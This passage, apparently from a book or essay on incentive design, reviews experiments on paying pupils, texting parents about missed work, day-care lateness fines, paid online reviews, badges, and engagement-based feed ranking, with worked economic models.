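A designer who plans to pay only for a while needs to know what R will be after the payments stop. Fryer found that a year after the Dallas payments ended, the reading advantage of pupils tested in English was about half its original size and no longer distinguishable from zero. The losses among pupils tested in Spanish had disappeared. The benefits of many school programmes fade in the same way, and there is no sign that the children had come to dislike reading. Levitt and colleagues cite four other studies that followed pupils after rewards ended and found little evidence of crowding out.

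In their own experiment, however, pupils who had been offered $10, the amount that did not raise scores, did worse on later tests without rewards, by roughly 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. Those offered $20 or a trophy showed no consistent change. Most of the separate estimates for the $10 group are imprecise, but together they are hard to attribute to chance. The small offer may have led pupils to think of the test as paid work without paying enough to make the effort worthwhile.

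The largest lasting effects come from Houston. Two years after the payments stopped, pupils who had started strong in mathematics were 0.33 standard deviations ahead of similar pupils in the comparison schools. The weakest pupils were no better at mathematics and 0.13 standard deviations behind in reading, though that loss is only borderline significant. Fryer and colleagues attribute the loss to these pupils shifting effort from other subjects to mathematics. A child who reads less for a year can fall behind even if the child's liking for books, and so R, never changes.

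## Parents who cannot see schoolwork, and parents fined for lateness

A school district that pays pupils for grades or attendance can check both in its own records. Parents often care more than their child about the long-term benefits of schooling, but they see little of the school day and mostly rely on the child to tell them about it. A teenager who has skipped a class has good reason to hide it from them.

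### What parents in Los Angeles did not know

Bergman (2021), in *Parent-Child Information Frictions and Human Capital Investment*, tested what happens when parents are told about missing schoolwork without having to ask. The 2011 trial covered 306 high-school students at a school in a poor part of Los Angeles. Randomly chosen parents received messages, mostly texts, listing their child's missing assignments, with page and problem numbers where possible. The typical family got ten messages in six months. The other parents got the usual report cards and could attend a conference with teachers once a semester, which about 15 per cent did.

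Students whose parents got no messages failed to hand in about 20 per cent of their assignments. The messages cut this by a quarter and reduced skipped classes by 28 per cent. Average grades rose by 0.19 standard deviations, and about two-thirds of that gain remained seven months after the messages stopped. Grades also rose in the classes of teachers who took no part in the scheme, which suggests the gain was not just the result of teachers marking these students generously to avoid calls from their parents. The effect on test scores is less certain. Mathematics scores rose by 0.21 standard deviations in Bergman's preferred estimate but by only 0.08 with fewer statistical adjustments, and English scores hardly changed.

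After the school year ended, the survey asked parents how many mathematics assignments their child had missed. Those who had received no messages underestimated the number by 14 on average. The messages reduced this error by five or six, though that estimate comes from only 91 parents and is borderline significant. Parents in both groups asked about schoolwork almost five times a week, so they did not lack interest. But those who got the messages were nearly twice as likely to say that their child told them too little.

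Why don't parents assume the worst when a child shows them nothing? In Bergman's model, a hard-working child shows the parents any report the school produces, and an idle child hides it. Let h be the probability that parents initially give to having a hard-working child, and r the chance that a report exists. If the child shows them nothing, the probability becomes

(1 − r)h ÷ (1 − rh).

Suppose parents are initially 60 per cent confident that their child is working. If the school produces a report only 20 per cent of the time, silence lowers their confidence to 55 per cent. If it produces one 90 per cent of the time, silence lowers it to 13 per cent. Parents therefore suspect an idle child less when the school rarely produces reports.

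Bergman fitted the model to the survey answers and school records, and attributed 54 per cent of the gain in effort to easier monitoring and 42 per cent to more accurate beliefs. This split is rough because the model treats effort as a yes or no. In a simulation, raising the chance of a school report to 85 per cent and making sure parents knew this produced about half the gain that the messages did.

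### What parents in Brazil would pay to know

Bursztyn and Coffman (2012), in *The Schooling Decision*, measured how much parents value this kind of control. They studied poor families around Brasília who already received 120 reais a month, about $60, as long as a child aged 13 to 15 attended at least 85 per cent of school days. Parents chose between this payment and various sums with no attendance condition. To make the choices matter, the local government put one of them into effect for four months for 5 per cent of the families.

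A parent who cared only about money would choose 120 reais without the condition over 120 reais with it. But 82 per cent of parents preferred 120 reais with the condition to a larger sum without it, and 63 per cent still did when the larger sum was 180 reais. On average, parents gave up at least 37 reais a month, over 6 per cent of household income, to keep the condition.

Parents in another randomly chosen group were first offered free text messages telling them when their child missed school. Only about 20 per cent of these parents would then give up money to keep the condition, or 34 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups. A third group learned that nobody would tell the child if the condition was removed. Only about 18 per cent of them would pay to keep it, presumably because they could take the larger sum and let the child believe the condition still applied. Parents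 therefore seem to have valued the condition mainly as a way to control the child.

Bursztyn and Coffman found no significant difference in patience between these children and their parents, so impatience doesn't explain why the children needed controlling. But the parents expected more from school. The median parent thought a college degree would add 1,143 reais to the child's monthly income, compared with 800 for the median child.

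### How monitoring replaces payment

Bursztyn and Coffman's model shows why a parent who sees more can pay less. Suppose going to school costs the child k more than the child expects to gain from it. The parent promises a reward w for attendance, but has information that is right only with probability q, which lies between 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and 1. A child who attends gets the reward with probability q. A child who skips school gets it by mistake with probability 1 − q. The child therefore attends if

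qw − k ≥ (1 − q)w, which means w ≥ k ÷ (2q − 1).

The table takes k as 10 and supposes that the parent values attendance at 25.

| Accuracy q | Reward needed | Parent's average cost | Left for the child after k | Does the parent offer it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20 | No |
| 0.75 | 20 | 15 | 5 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 12.5 | 11.25 | 1.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | Yes |

Once the parent is offering a reward, better information lets the parent pay the child less. But if the information is too poor, the parent offers no reward at all, so the child does best when the parent knows just enough to make an offer. This may explain why, when the researchers put the same choices to the children, 54 per cent also said they would give up money to keep the attendance condition. The children's answers had no consequences, unlike their parents', but 93 per cent of the parents said they rewarded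 attendance in some way, so the children had rewards to lose.

The Brazilian study doesn't show that monitoring works without payment, because all the families would still receive a transfer and the researchers did not set out to measure the effect on attendance. The Los Angeles trial is better evidence, because it raised effort without offering anyone money. Incentives still accounted for part of that effect. Parents who got messages took away privileges, mostly phones, television, internet and video games, about twice as often. The messages let them tie incentives they already controlled to what the child had actually done.

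Bergman estimates that the messages cost $156 per student for each 0.1 standard deviations of improvement in grades or mathematics scores, compared with $538, a figure from Fryer's work, for paying high-school students. Automation could bring the cost of messages below $10. These figures leave out the parents' time and the effect on a child of losing a phone. The messages also dealt with a fairly easy problem, since a student with a missing worksheet knows what to do about it. Fryer's New York pupils did not know how to raise their test scores.

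### Paying children to eat vegetables

Paying people for a behavior also requires monitoring it. In *Habit formation in children*, Loewenstein, Price and Volpp (2016) rewarded children in 40 Utah schools for eating a serving of fruit or vegetables with a school lunch. For three or five weeks, each child who did so got a token worth 25 cents at a school shop, carnival or book fair. The researchers posted observers beside the cafeteria bins to see what about 8,000 children had eaten.

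| Share of children eating at least one serving | Three weeks of tokens | Five weeks of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 39.9% | 37.6% |
| During | 76.4% | 79.5% |
| First month after | 49.6% | 58.5% |
| Second month after | 48.1% | 54.0% |

Some schools worried that children were hiding vegetables in their milk cartons to earn a token. Any such cheating would have inflated the figures for the weeks when tokens were offered, but not for the later weeks, when children had nothing to gain by it.

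The experiment had no control group, so something else could have raised consumption. Loewenstein and colleagues reduced this risk by starting the scheme at different times in different schools. They also considered whether the observers, who stayed after the tokens stopped, were pressuring the children. An earlier trial by Just and Price makes this less likely, because consumption fell back to its old level after only five days of rewards, even though observers were still present.

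The children's own reward for eating vegetables, R, seems to have risen. If the payments crowded out any motivation, something else more than made up for the loss. The children may have formed a habit or come to like the food, or eating it may have become more acceptable among their friends. A habit should grow stronger with repetition, and the five-week schools did keep more of the gain, but the difference is statistically significant in some tests and not in others. The gain may also fade later. Loewenstein and colleagues cite a trial that gave children stickers and small gifts for four weeks and found little effect six months later.

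During the token weeks, getting one more child to eat a serving cost about 50 cents, twice the value of a token, because half of the tokens went to children who would have eaten a serving anyway. Including the two months after those weeks lowers the cost to about 28 cents.

### A ten-shekel fine in Haifa

At a day-care centre, the parents are the agents. The manager wants them to collect their children on time so that the teachers can go home, but a parent may gain from another 20 minutes at work. For *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini counted late pickups at ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 4 p.m. Their contract with parents did not mention lateness, and parents rarely came after 4:30.

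For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pickups. At the start of the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four centres introduced no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

| Average late pickups per centre each week | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without |
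|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–12, fine in force | 17.6 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 13–16, fine in force | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled and stayed high for the four weeks after the fine ended. The pattern is unlikely to be chance, even with only ten centres. Late pickups rose by more than five a week in every centre with the fine and by less than one in every centre without it. If the fine had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 210 chance that the six centres randomly chosen for it were the six with the largest increases.

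The fine was small compared with the monthly fee of 1,400 shekels. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour, so a parent who came half an hour late paid roughly the going rate for childcare. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness, but that does not explain why a small one increased it.

### A price, or a sign that nothing worse would follow

In one explanation, parents are selfish and rational but don't know how strict the manager is. Suppose coming late is worth 15 shekels to a parent, who thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that one more late pickup will make the centre expel the child. Expulsion would cost the parent 3,000 shekels, so the expected loss is 30 shekels. Coming late is worth 15 − 30 = −15 shekels, so the parent comes on time.

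A fined parent may reason that a manager willing to expel children would have done so already, and that one who charges 10 shekels probably has nothing worse in store. The parent then stops fearing expulsion, and lateness is worth 15 − 10 = 5. If the fear had remained, lateness would be worth −25 with the fine. When the fine ends, the parent still thinks the manager is mild and keeps coming late.

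The other explanation is that the fine changed what parents felt they owed the teachers. Before the fine, a parent may have seen a teacher who stayed late as generous and felt it was wrong to take advantage. The fine turned the extra time into something the parent could buy. If the guilt felt as bad as losing 20 shekels, lateness was worth a net 15 − 20 = −5 shekels to this parent before the fine, and 15 − 10 = 5 once the fine had replaced the guilt. Both explanations predict the same rise in late pickups, so we can't tell them apart by counting late pickups.

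The two explanations differ in how easily they account for the last four weeks, when the fine was gone but parents still came late. Parents would still remember what they had learned about the manager, but one might expect their guilt to return. To explain the continued lateness in terms of guilt, Gneezy and Rustichini have to add a further rule, "Once a commodity, always a commodity", and they concede that needing three social norms to explain three facts is not ideal.

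They do have some evidence from another experiment that mentioning money changes how people see a task. They paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test, and those who were also offered a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered nothing extra.

A third possibility is that some parents' lateness encourages others to come late. If one child is still waiting, a teacher has to stay anyway, so a second late parent causes hardly any more trouble. The fine may have moved the centres from having few late parents to having many. The weekly figures fit a gradual change. Late pickups fell from 8 to 6.5 per centre in the first week of the fine, then rose in the following weeks. Parents might have been testing the manager, or copying each other.

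### When fines reduced lateness

The opposite happened in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris whose 32 after-school centres began fining late parents in January 2013. Late pickups fell by about 40 per cent, from an estimated 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013 (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014, *La construction d'une sanction*).

The French fine was €1 to €10 for each quarter of an hour, rising with the family's income, so a well-off parent who came an hour late paid €40. A working group that included parents had spent a year designing the scheme, partly to make an hour's lateness cost more than a nanny. The town told parents that the reason for the fine was the trouble lateness caused staff, who had families of their own.

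The town also warned that it might exclude the children of parents who kept coming late, without saying exactly when. French parents therefore could not conclude that the fine was the worst that could happen, which matters for the first explanation of the Haifa result. But the town changed so many things at once that its success doesn't show which change mattered.

The estimate for 2012 comes from the 11 centres that had kept complete records. Comparing only those centres over the first five months of each year gives a similar fall, from 271 late pickups to 157. A more serious weakness is that every centre had the fine, so Deschamps and Pénin can't rule out other causes. Lateness was also rarer in Asnières before the fine, at about 0.6 per cent of pickups compared with about 5 per cent in the Haifa centres, so the French habit of punctuality may have been harder to break.

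Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) surveyed people on this question in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*. Respondents said that fines would make them less likely to be late, and returned to their original answers once the fine ended. Their reasons gave little support to either of Gneezy and Rustichini's main explanations. Metcalf and colleagues point out that a survey is not a field experiment, and that people may not predict well how they would behave after several weeks of fines. But given these answers and a successful scheme in France, the Haifa result is best read as an effect that a small fine can have in some circumstances.

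### When the designer acts for the agent's own good

The manager of a day-care centre fines late parents for the sake of the teachers. If the fine fully compensated the teachers for their time, more lateness might suit everyone. In Haifa the fine did not compensate them, because the money went to the owner and the teachers got nothing extra for staying.

A parent who takes away a child's phone over a missing worksheet claims to be acting for the child's good. The parent's objective, G, and the child's reward, R, then both concern the child's life, and the question is whose judgement of that life should count.

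The parent's case is strongest where the child has the facts wrong. The median parent in the Brazilian study estimated a college graduate's average monthly wage at 1,500 reais, and the median child estimated 1,117. The true average was 1,844, so the parents were closer. But a designer can correct such a mistake by giving the child the facts and letting the child decide. Bursztyn and Coffman cite work by Jensen in the Dominican Republic, where pupils also underestimated what schooling would earn them. After learning the true figures, the least poor pupils were less likely to drop out.

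If the child knows the facts and still prefers an afternoon off, the parent may appeal to what the child will think in ten years. That is hard to check, and the designer's intervention can influence what the child later thinks. Many of the Utah children went on eating vegetables without tokens, which suggests that they came to like vegetables or at least got used to them. But tokens for sweets might also have created a lasting taste, and that would not show that the children were better off, so the case for vegetables rests on the evidence about health.

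What the child goes through now also matters, even if the parent is right about the future. In the model of school attendance, a parent with perfect information pays the child just enough to make up for the burden of attending. In Los Angeles, parents relied more on punishment, and Bergman warns that steady bad news could cause tension at home. A parent who looks only at the grades will ignore the lost phone and the quarrels. As on the walk home from school, payments leave the child at least as well off as before, while punishments can make the child bear the burden of the change. So a parent acting for the child has a reason to prefer payment, even where monitoring and punishment would be cheaper.

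## Consumers: paid reviews, badges and feeds ranked by clicks

A shop can hardly fine a customer for not leaving a review, as a day-care centre can fine a parent for being late, so it has to ask, pay, or make reviewing more attractive. Zhang and Parkes include a retailer who wants reviews among their examples. Ben-Porat and colleagues add navigation apps such as Waze, which depend on drivers to report incidents and could reward them with coupons. In principle, a firm could compute its payments as carefully as the parents did for the walk home, but the offers firms have tested are much simpler.

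A platform that ranks posts or videos has a different problem. Even if its only aim is to please its users, it has to infer what pleases them, mostly from what they click on and how long they stay.

### Why few customers write reviews

Writing a review takes a few minutes, and other people get most of the benefit. Suppose a customer values giving an opinion at 1 and the effort at −3, and the review would help 50 later shoppers by 0.2 each. The review is then worth 1 + 10 − 3 = 8 to everyone together but −2 to the customer, who doesn't write it. No later shopper gains enough to pay for it alone, so the shop or the platform has to pay. *Do Incentives to Review Help the Market?* (Fradkin and Holtz, 2022) cites a 1999 result by Avery, Resnick and Zeckhauser that people supply too few evaluations unless someone pays them suitably.

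The people who write reviews may also be unusual. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* describes an experiment in which people reviewed their employers. Those who could choose whether to write gave a different spread of opinions from those who had to. Fairly high payments and an appeal to people's wish to help others both reduced the difference. Payment could therefore make reviews more representative as well as more numerous.

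### What a coupon buys

In *Stimulating Online Reviews by Combining Financial Incentives and Social Norms* (2018), Burtch, Hong and colleagues tested a small payment on 2,000 customers of a Chinese retailer of children's clothes. They randomly assigned each customer to one of five groups after a purchase, and four groups got a text message asking for a review. In some groups the message also offered a coupon worth 10 yuan, about $1.50, or mentioned that 3,786 other buyers had written reviews the month before.

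| Message | Reviews written |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Request only | 27 |
| Request and coupon | 73 |
| Request and number of other reviewers | 41 |
| Request, coupon and number of other reviewers | 70 |

The coupon clearly increased the number of reviews. If the groups were the same size, about 27 of the 73 reviewers who earned a coupon would have written a review without one, so each additional review cost the shop about 16 yuan in coupons.

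Customers offered only the coupon wrote reviews no longer than those from customers whom the shop had simply asked. This is unsurprising, because the retailer paid for any review, however short. Customers who learned how many others had written reviews wrote longer ones, and the combined message produced many reviews that were also about 50 per cent longer. The evidence on length is weaker than the evidence on the number of reviews, since it comes from only 227 reviews, averaging 13 Chinese characters, or roughly 13 English words.

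Airbnb, the short-term rental website, ran a much larger experiment from 2014 to 2016 on listings that had no reviews yet, where one more should matter most. If a guest had not written a review about eight or nine days after leaving, Airbnb sent a reminder. For a random half of some 650,000 listings, the reminder also offered a $25 coupon for a review. According to Fradkin and Holtz, the offer raised the share of guests who wrote a review from 24.2 to 37 per cent. Airbnb therefore promised nearly three coupons for every additional review.

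The additional reviews were slightly less favourable, and the average rating fell by 0.07 stars to about 4.4 out of 5, apparently because the coupon drew reviews from guests whose stays had been mediocre. A platform should want such reviews if satisfied guests are otherwise more likely to write. The listings temporarily got about 1 per cent more bookings, but the total number of nights sold did not change, and the effect on revenue was indistinguishable from zero. Complaints did not become less common, and guests who stayed at these listings used Airbnb slightly less afterwards.

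Fradkin and Holtz give two reasons why the paid reviews had little effect. Most of these listings would soon have been reviewed by other guests, so the paid review only arrived a little earlier. Airbnb also showed no star rating until a listing had three reviews, and then rounded the average to the nearest half star. If the other two guests gave 5 and 4, the page showed 4.5 stars whether the paid guest gave 4 or 5. An extra review should matter more to a seller who can't get any business without one. In an experiment by Pallais (2014), hiring new workers online and leaving them positive feedback greatly increased later demand for them.

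The coupon closed the gap between the reviews guests wrote and the reviews Airbnb wanted. But the number of reviews was a proxy for how well guests and hosts were matched, and the matches did not improve.

### Reviewing after the money stops

Paying a customer for one review may also affect the unpaid reviews they write later. In *Financial Incentives Dampen Altruism in Online Prosocial Contributions*, Dandan Qiao and her collaborators studied more than a million Amazon reviewers, using machine learning to identify those who had received cash or free or discounted products for a review. The unpaid reviews these people wrote afterward were shorter, more positive and less carefully written. Qiao told NUS Computing, the computing school of the National University of Singapore, that they also wrote fewer of them. The decline was larger for people who had written more paid reviews.

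This looks like crowding out, but sellers did not choose the paid reviewers at random. They may have approached people at the height of their enthusiasm for reviewing, which would have faded anyway. *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform* provides better evidence by comparing a platform that introduced rewards for everyone at once with Amazon over the same period. After the rewards began, the platform's existing reviewers took part less, though their reviews were no worse than before. Average quality still fell, probably because of the new reviewers the money attracted. Together, the two studies give fairly good evidence that payment can reduce voluntary reviewing, and weaker evidence that it makes a given person write carelessly.

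Paid reviews can still be well written. Amazon's Vine programme gives selected reviewers free products. *Text Performance on the Vine Stage?* finds that Vine reviews are less impartial than ordinary ones but more coherent and richer in relevant detail. A reviewer who hopes to stay in such a programme has a reason to write well that a shopper with a single coupon lacks.

### Why Amazon banned most paid reviews

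Many of the payments for reviews on Amazon came from sellers, who gain from a five-star rating whether or not the product deserves it. Reviewers who hope for more free products can guess this. *Are incentivized reviews still biased even with full disclosure?*, an article by Ryan in the trade publication RetailWire, describes how a team from the universities of Florida and South Carolina studied thousands of Amazon reviews. Reviewers who had received a product for free rated it nearly half a star higher than other people rated the same product.

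These reviewers had disclosed the gift, as US Federal Trade Commission guidance requires, yet the products still sold better. Shoppers evidently didn't discount the ratings enough. Disclosure leaves each reader to work out how much a gift has inflated a rating, and few have any way to do so.

In October 2016 Amazon stopped sellers from giving products away in exchange for reviews. *Do Incentivized Reviews Poison the Well?* (Park, Aziz and Lee, 2022) estimates how unpaid reviews changed afterwards. Products received more of them, and shoppers found them more helpful, but both effects faded. The reviews also became shorter and more negative, with fewer pictures, and those changes lasted. Ratings may have fallen because paid praise had encouraged unpaid reviewers to be generous too.

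Having platforms rather than sellers pay for reviews doesn't ensure a balanced set, even if they pay regardless of the rating, when customers can choose which products to review. Airbnb paid for any honest review, and its ratings fell slightly. The platform that introduced rewards for everyone also paid regardless of the rating, but its reviews became more positive. Customers there wrote a disproportionate number of reviews of products that already had high ratings.

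### Badges as a reward for contributing

Some large review sites don't pay reviewers. *Motivation of User-Generated Content Contribution* notes that Yelp lets readers mark a review as "useful", "funny" or "cool" and gives its best contributors the title of Elite. Other sites award badges, which appear beside a user's name and cost the site almost nothing.

*Steering User Behavior with Badges* (Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues, 2013) models how a badge affects someone who would contribute a little anyway. A user has a preferred mix of activities, such as asking questions, answering them, voting on others' posts, and doing something away from the site. The user can choose a different mix, with a penalty that grows with the square of its distance from the preferred one. A badge has a fixed value, but an early badge is worth more than a late one because the user may leave the site for good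 after any action.

Suppose a user likes to spend 20 per cent of actions on voting and the rest on other things. A badge for voting is worth 10 to this user, who has a 10 per cent chance of leaving after each action. Let U(n) be the value of the user's position when the badge is still n votes away, and x the share of actions the user now gives to voting. The user chooses x to maximise

U(n) = 0.9 × [x·U(n − 1) + (1 − x)·U(n)] − 2(x − 0.2)²,

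with U(0) = 10. The factor of 2 is there because more voting also means less of everything else, and both changes count towards the distance. Working backwards from the badge gives these shares:

| Votes still needed | 10 | 5 | 3 | 1 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of actions spent on voting | 25% | 41% | 53% | 66% | 20% |

The user votes more and more as the badge gets nearer. A user who is ten votes away may well leave before earning it, so the next vote adds little, but a user who is one vote away gets the whole reward with the next vote. Once the user has the badge, voting brings no further reward and falls back to 20 per cent.

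Anderson and colleagues looked for this pattern on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Its Electorate badge goes to users who vote on 600 questions. The researchers lined up users' records by the day each person earned the badge and averaged them. Voting on questions climbed in the weeks before that day, then dropped almost at once to near its old level. Voting on answers, which did not count towards the 600, fell as the day approached. Asking and answering questions hardly changed, so most of the extra voting came from time that users would have spent away from the site.

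In the model, a badge stops motivating users once they earn it, so the best threshold for awarding it is often surprisingly high. The model also implies that a site offering several badges for the same activity does better to spread out their thresholds than to set them close together.

### How many users a badge really moves

An average can rise sharply when only a few people change their behaviour. In *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites*, Hoernle, Kehne and colleagues (2020) examined 6,916 users who earned the Electorate badge between 2017 and 2019, using a model that allowed each user to respond differently to the badge. About 20 per cent voted much more before they earned it, and most of these users almost stopped voting afterwards. More than 40 per cent voted at a steady rate throughout and seem to have earned the badge without aiming for it.

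Some of the rise in the averages is also a statistical artefact. A user who ignores badges might vote once on half of all days and 19 times on the other half, for an average of 10 votes a day. The 600th vote, which earns the badge, is 19 times as likely to fall on a busy day as on a quiet one, so such users average about 18 votes on the day they earn it. Aligning everyone's records by that day therefore produces a peak even if the badge has no effect.

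Hoernle and colleagues also surveyed 70 active users, of whom 24 per cent chose badges as a motivation. That fits the estimate from the voting records. The earlier model may therefore describe a minority of users well, and site operators who judge their badges by the average will greatly overestimate how many people the badges influence. An Electorate badge also rewards a careless vote as much as a careful one, so more voting doesn't necessarily make the votes a better guide to which posts are good.

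### When a platform learns what users want from what they do

People who write reviews or vote on questions are doing work for the site, whereas people who scroll through a feed are there for their own benefit, and the platform chooses what they see next. Platforms usually rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, replies and viewing time. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking used predictions of ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or spend at least two minutes on it.

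A company that sells advertisements has a reason to keep people on its site. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) show that even a platform that cares only about its users can serve them badly if it treats their behaviour as a record of what they want. They compare it to a well-meaning host who refills a guest's empty bowl of crisps when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

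In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a reflective side. Each item appeals to the impulsive side with probability p, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective side decides whether to stay. It gets a value of v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Each item also takes time that would be worth 1 elsewhere.

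The reflective side wants 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average and gains v − 1 from each. After that, the impulsive side may keep the session going. There is a chance p of one unwanted item, p² of a second, p³ of a third and so on, which adds up to p ÷ (1 − p) items, each at a loss of 1. So

average session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p),

average welfare = (v − 1) ÷ (1 − q) − p ÷ (1 − p).

The user's reflective side knows roughly how visits turn out, and the user stays away if the average welfare is below zero. When v = 3 and q = 0.5, the user wants two items per visit and gains 2 from each.

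| Pull on the impulsive side, p | Items per visit | User's welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0, because the user quits | 0 |

Suppose the platform can change only p and tries to make sessions as long as possible. It will raise p to 0.8, where the user views three times as many items as at the start and gains nothing from the visit. The user would also end up with no gain under other numbers, because the platform can lengthen sessions by raising p as long as the user still gains something. Sessions keep getting longer until the platform raises p slightly too far and the user deletes the app.

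Welfare can also rise when sessions get longer. If the platform finds content that holds the user's interest for longer, so that q rises from 0.5 to 0.75 while p stays at 0, sessions double from two items to four and welfare doubles from 4 to 8. If p rises from 0 to two-thirds instead, sessions also double to four items, but welfare falls to 2. The platform can't distinguish these cases by session length.

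Content with a stronger pull can also be better for the user. If it is more valuable too, with v = 3 + 2p, welfare rises from 4 to 5 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls until it reaches zero at a p of about 0.88. A platform that raised p to lengthen sessions would help its users until p reached 0.5, after which further increases would harm them.

Long sessions can mislead the platform even when the user isn't acting on impulse. A user who needs to mend a tap may watch four instructional videos because none is clear, when one good video would have been better. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the content with the longest sessions is not the best for the user, it either has a stronger pull or takes longer to satisfy the user and gives less value per item. If no content has much pull and all of it has about the same value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

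The model can also show when a reminder to take a break would help. Suppose a fifth of all items are such reminders, which have no value and no pull and don't change the user's interest. With p at 0.75, the average visit shrinks from five items to four, counting the reminders, and the user's welfare doubles from 1 to 2. With p at 0, the same reminders lower welfare from 4 to 3.5.

All these figures rest on a value judgement that the reflective side's preferences are the user's real ones. Idle scrolling may also be pleasant while it lasts. If each unwanted item gave pleasure worth 0.5, the visit with p at 0.8 would be worth 2 instead of 0, which is half of what the user gets when p is 0.

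### An audit of Twitter's ranking

The model shows that engagement can be a poor guide, but not how poor it is on any real platform. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, measured this on Twitter before it was renamed X. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from the accounts that person followed, as a purely chronological feed would have shown.

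Participants then saw both sets in random order. For each tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it, what emotions the writer expressed and what they felt themselves. If a tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their view of each side. Comparing the ranked feed with the chronological one separates the effect of the ranking from the effect of the user's choice of accounts.

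| Engagement ranking compared with a chronological feed, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the writer | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The political tweets in the ranked feed were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people thought worse of their opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations, and slightly better of their own side. GPT-4, a language model, rated the writers' emotions and politics from the text alone, and its ratings gave broadly similar results, so the findings don't depend only on partisan readers' interpretations of the tweets.

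Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking than with a chronological feed. So for political tweets, people's behaviour conflicted with what they said they wanted, which fits the model. Across all tweets, however, they slightly preferred the ranked feed. Engagement was a weak guide to what these users said they wanted, but it was misleading mainly for political tweets.

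The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. A slightly worse opinion of the other party just after reading a tweet may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Guess and colleagues, which found that the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on users' hostility to the other party over periods of up to three months. That experiment couldn't detect a slower effect, in which people learn to write angrier posts because those get more attention. Such posts would also appear in chronological feeds, so comparing the two kinds of feed would understate the effect of engagement ranking.

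### Ranking by what users say they want

If users' behaviour is a poor guide to what they want, a platform could instead rank posts by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the tweets they had already collected. They scored each tweet 1 if the user said they wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then built a new feed from the ten highest-scoring tweets. The new feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and more happiness, than the engagement feed. It was also less partisan, and fewer of its tweets attacked a political group.

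Most of that improvement came from showing readers fewer tweets by their political opponents and fewer attacks on their own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as before. Readers' feelings about the two sides were no better than with the engagement feed. People seem to have meant it when they said they would rather not hear from the other party, so this bias isn't just an impulse that a calmer user would correct.

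The result might be different with more tweets to choose from. The simulation had only about 20 per person, half of them selected by engagement ranking, so polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce. Milli and colleagues also tried a variant that ranked the less hostile tweet higher when two had the same score. It greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more of their own side. But this variant no longer relies only on users' wishes. The designer has added the aim of showing people less hostility, and has to justify that aim on other grounds.

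### Why platforms still rely on behaviour

The strongest practical argument for using engagement data is that it is plentiful. Every user produces it all day without effort, whereas most never answer a survey or press a button to say they don't want a recommendation. Kleinberg and colleagues put the difference in volume at orders of magnitude. A platform choosing among millions of posts for each person can't base every choice on a handful of answers. Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings have a related problem, since a quick rating may not reflect what the user would say on reflection.

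What people say they want can also be misleading. Someone may ask for long articles about pension reform because they would like to be the kind of person who reads them, then scroll past every one. Others answer carelessly. Milli and colleagues excluded participants who failed attention checks, but acknowledge that answering questions about 20 tweets in a row may have tired the rest. People also give up nothing by saying they value something, whereas someone who spends an hour on it has at least given up that hour.

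Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms combine surveys with engagement data, using a small number of surveys to find out where engagement can be trusted. If people report more satisfaction after longer sessions, the platform can keep using session length as a guide. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, people probably value the content but find it hard to stop. Asking people how long they had meant to stay gives a rough measure of p, because in the model all unintended time comes from the impulsive side.

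In the model, visiting is also more deliberate than staying, because the impulsive side can prolong a visit but only the reflective side decides whether to make one. Some users may have better things to do, so that their time is worth 1.5 per item instead of 1. With v at 3 and q at 0.5 as before, they quit once p passes two-thirds, while the others stay until p passes 0.8. Raising p past two-thirds would therefore lengthen sessions among the users who remained, but fewer people would come back.

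## Learning machines that do better with a reward other than the designer's goal

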